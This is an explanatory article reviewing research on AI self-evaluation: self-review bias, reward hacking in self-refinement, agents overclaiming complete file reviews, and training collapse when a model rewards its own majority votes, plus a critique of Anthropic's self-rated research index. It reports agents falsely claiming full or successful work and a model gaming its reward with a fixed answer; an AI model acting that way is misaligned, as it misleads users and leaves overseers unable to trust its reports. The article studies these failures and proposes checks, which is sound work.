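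Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, average risk ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias was also much weaker for patches that another model had written, even when the conversation presented them as the judge's own. So a developer who tests a self-review prompt on a fixed set of patches from other models can miss the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple prompts, so the size of the bias after hours of agent work is unknown.

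The shared conversation also matters when a model revises its work repeatedly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had one model act as both author and judge, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the author then rewrote it. Three human graders with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria. No grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

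With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Since the model was the same, seeing the earlier rounds must have inflated the judge's scores. The gap between judge and human scores was large when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw one round and the other saw three.

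Both the judge and the human graders gave higher scores for grammar and punctuation as the essays were revised. The human scores for depth, detail and style either levelled off after one revision or fell. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was smaller with GPT-4, and the human graders did rate its later essays higher.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same flaws because they are the same model. They never tried two different models, so they can't separate this from the effect of shared context. Khullar and colleagues' results support the role of context with newer models and a different task, though their work is not a replication. Both sets of results support having the model judge each version in a new conversation, which is an easy precaution.

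### False reports of success

In its final message, an agent also assesses its own work, and this is often the only assessment its user reads. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within the models' context limits. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

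The agent missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the missed files in another 27.5 percent. The table gives the combined share of these misleading reports for some of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Misleading reports among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 96% |
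| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 83% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

The tool records show which files an agent covered, but the language model Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether the agent's report was misleading. It comes from the same family as three of the models it judged. Because the judge received the list of missed files, favouritism could have little effect on its verdicts about clear claims, but more on its verdicts about vaguely worded ones. This problem does not affect the overall finding, but the ranking of Claude models against GPT models would be more convincing with a second judge from another developer.

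Other studies find the same tendency when agents finish a task but get it wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asks agents for the probability that a coding attempt will succeed. All three agents overestimated their success rates, which were 35 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent for Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent doing business tasks almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Coding mistakes produced error messages that the agent could act on, but the software gave no error when it broke a company's policy.

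*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies agents' false claims about their work, 69.3 percent of which overstate what the work achieved. In one case, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. The agent reported that everything was complete after two tests passed, but its code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had a composite key, and the tests didn't expose the omission.

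### Training on the model's own votes

A self-check's mistakes matter more once it supplies the training reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which a model writes 32 answers to a mathematics problem, and every answer that agrees with the most common result earns a reward of 1. If 13 answers give the correct result, 48, and 15 give 84, training makes 84 more likely. The method needs no answer key, but it depends on the most common result being right often enough.

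When trained on its own scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first improved about as fast as it did with correct answers, and its peak accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double its accuracy before training. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75 percent of the final level reached with correct answers, then collapsed.

The reward rose sharply at the same moment. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, because answers that never vary always agree with the majority. Unlike the loopholes in a separate judge, this one doesn't depend on a grading flaw, because the reward measures only agreement.

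Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. A small set of problems with known answers, 1 percent of the data, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. Using the original model's majority answers as labels, instead of those from the model in training, also kept training stable, because the model could no longer change its own labels.

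Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern of early gains and later failure:

- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests majority votes and self-certainty, a reward for confident answers. Both failed in prolonged training for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable with majority votes but collapsed with self-certainty after about 200 steps.
- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares four rewards based on a model's certainty on programming problems. They help early, but long training risks reinforcing wrong programs.
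- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that such rewards all amplify the model's existing preferences, and that every method it tested eventually failed, whatever the settings.

In *Co-rewarding* (2025), performance declined sharply when models were trained with ordinary majority votes, but remained stable with a method that also uses rephrased versions of each problem. A model that gave the same answer to every problem would presumably still be rewarded under this method, so the stability may depend on how long training runs.

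### Why wrong votes can still train a model

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why the early gains are possible. Training adds up the parameter changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one shared model. Any single question accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong majority vote on one question therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

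Suppose each of B questions contributes a change of length s, and ρ is the average cosine between pairs of changes (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated). The total has length

s√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The total grows only as √B if ρ is 0, but eventually grows in proportion to B if ρ is positive. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.02 for changes based on correct answers and under 0.0005 for the errors from majority voting. With 256 questions, the changes based on correct answers add up to about 40s and the errors to at most 17s. The 17s limit assumes a full-length error on every question, though only some questions have errors.

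The researchers then compared different rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column estimates the cosine with the change that correct answers would produce, in the limit of a very large batch. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
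| Correct labels, reversed according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, reversed according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Training kept its direction when about a fifth of the labels were reversed at random, but almost entirely lost it when a similar share were reversed in ways that always favoured short answers. The experiments with separate judges showed the same difference between random and repeated errors.

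Training a model on its own majority votes can also correct wrong majority answers on other problems. After 20 steps of this training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer had changed from wrong to correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems. That is about three times the rate expected from sampling the answers again.

But training with correct answers still raised accuracy more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with self-generated labels and to 84.5 percent with correct ones. The runs also lasted only about 20 steps, and the theory assumes that the errors remain unrelated. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, the error had become the same on nearly every question, and a larger batch gives no protection against that.

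The two groups disagree on whether labels from the original model are a good substitute for updated ones. Shafayat and colleagues found that the original labels trained the model about as well. Wilson and colleagues found them nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but much less effective at moving the model in the right direction. The groups tested different models and measured different things, so the disagreement is unresolved.

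### Where self-checking works

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying the factors confirms a factorisation that may have taken a long search, and substituting a solution into an equation shows whether it holds. In such cases a model can reliably grade answers to problems it rarely solves, and using its verdicts for selection or training can improve on its usual answers.

Software offers many checks of this kind, because a crash or a failed command doesn't depend on what the model believes. When the agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment found a fault in their own work, the solution was wrong 93 percent of the time. They repaired only about half of the faults they correctly detected, but their success rate rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. For individual agents, the gain ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

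When an agent checks its own work, a failure is strong evidence of an error, but a pass is only weak evidence that the work is correct. An error message usually comes from the computer, while a pass also depends on the agent having thought of the right test. For example, an agent that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year can write a test that expects 29 February 1900 to exist, run it and see it pass. Comparing the output with a trusted date library would expose the mistake, even if the same agent ran the comparison.

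Self-checking also improves with training. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a first solution and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, take over to check and repair it. They then trained the smaller model on the successful continuations. Across three Qwen3.5 models, single-attempt success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. These gains were 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than those from training on complete solutions by GLM-5.2, which suggests that models benefit from practicing on the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

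### Anthropic's self-rated research index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. In June, the company's *When AI builds itself* had argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. An internal rating is a reasonable response to that problem, and reading thousands of work records by hand would be slow.

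The evidence above doesn't show that the figure is too high. Deciding who led a piece of work is a different task from judging its quality, and GPT-4's treatment of its own summaries shows that a model can also give itself too little credit. The true share depends on how often the rater credits Claude with leading work that it did lead (the true positive rate, T) and work that it didn't (the false positive rate, F). A reported 26 percent corresponds to a true share of 20 percent if T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, and to 35 percent if T = 0.7 and F = 0.02.

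The February figure limits how often the rater could have given false credit. A rater that wrongly counted 10 percent of the work Claude didn't lead would have reported about 10 percent even if Claude had led nothing. If the rater's error rates stayed the same, it wrongly counted at most about 1 percent of that work, and false credit could explain only about one of the 26 percentage points.

The weak point is the assumption that the error rates stayed the same. By August, Claude was doing more of the work and may have written more of the records that the rater read. If those records overstate what Claude did, as agents' reports often do, F could have risen without any change to the rater. Using a newer model as the rater could also have changed both rates.

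People who know the projects could check this by rating a random sample from each month without seeing the model's verdict. If they judged 300 pieces of work not to be led by Claude, they could measure a 5 percent false positive rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Using a second model from another developer would cost less, but the same records might mislead it.
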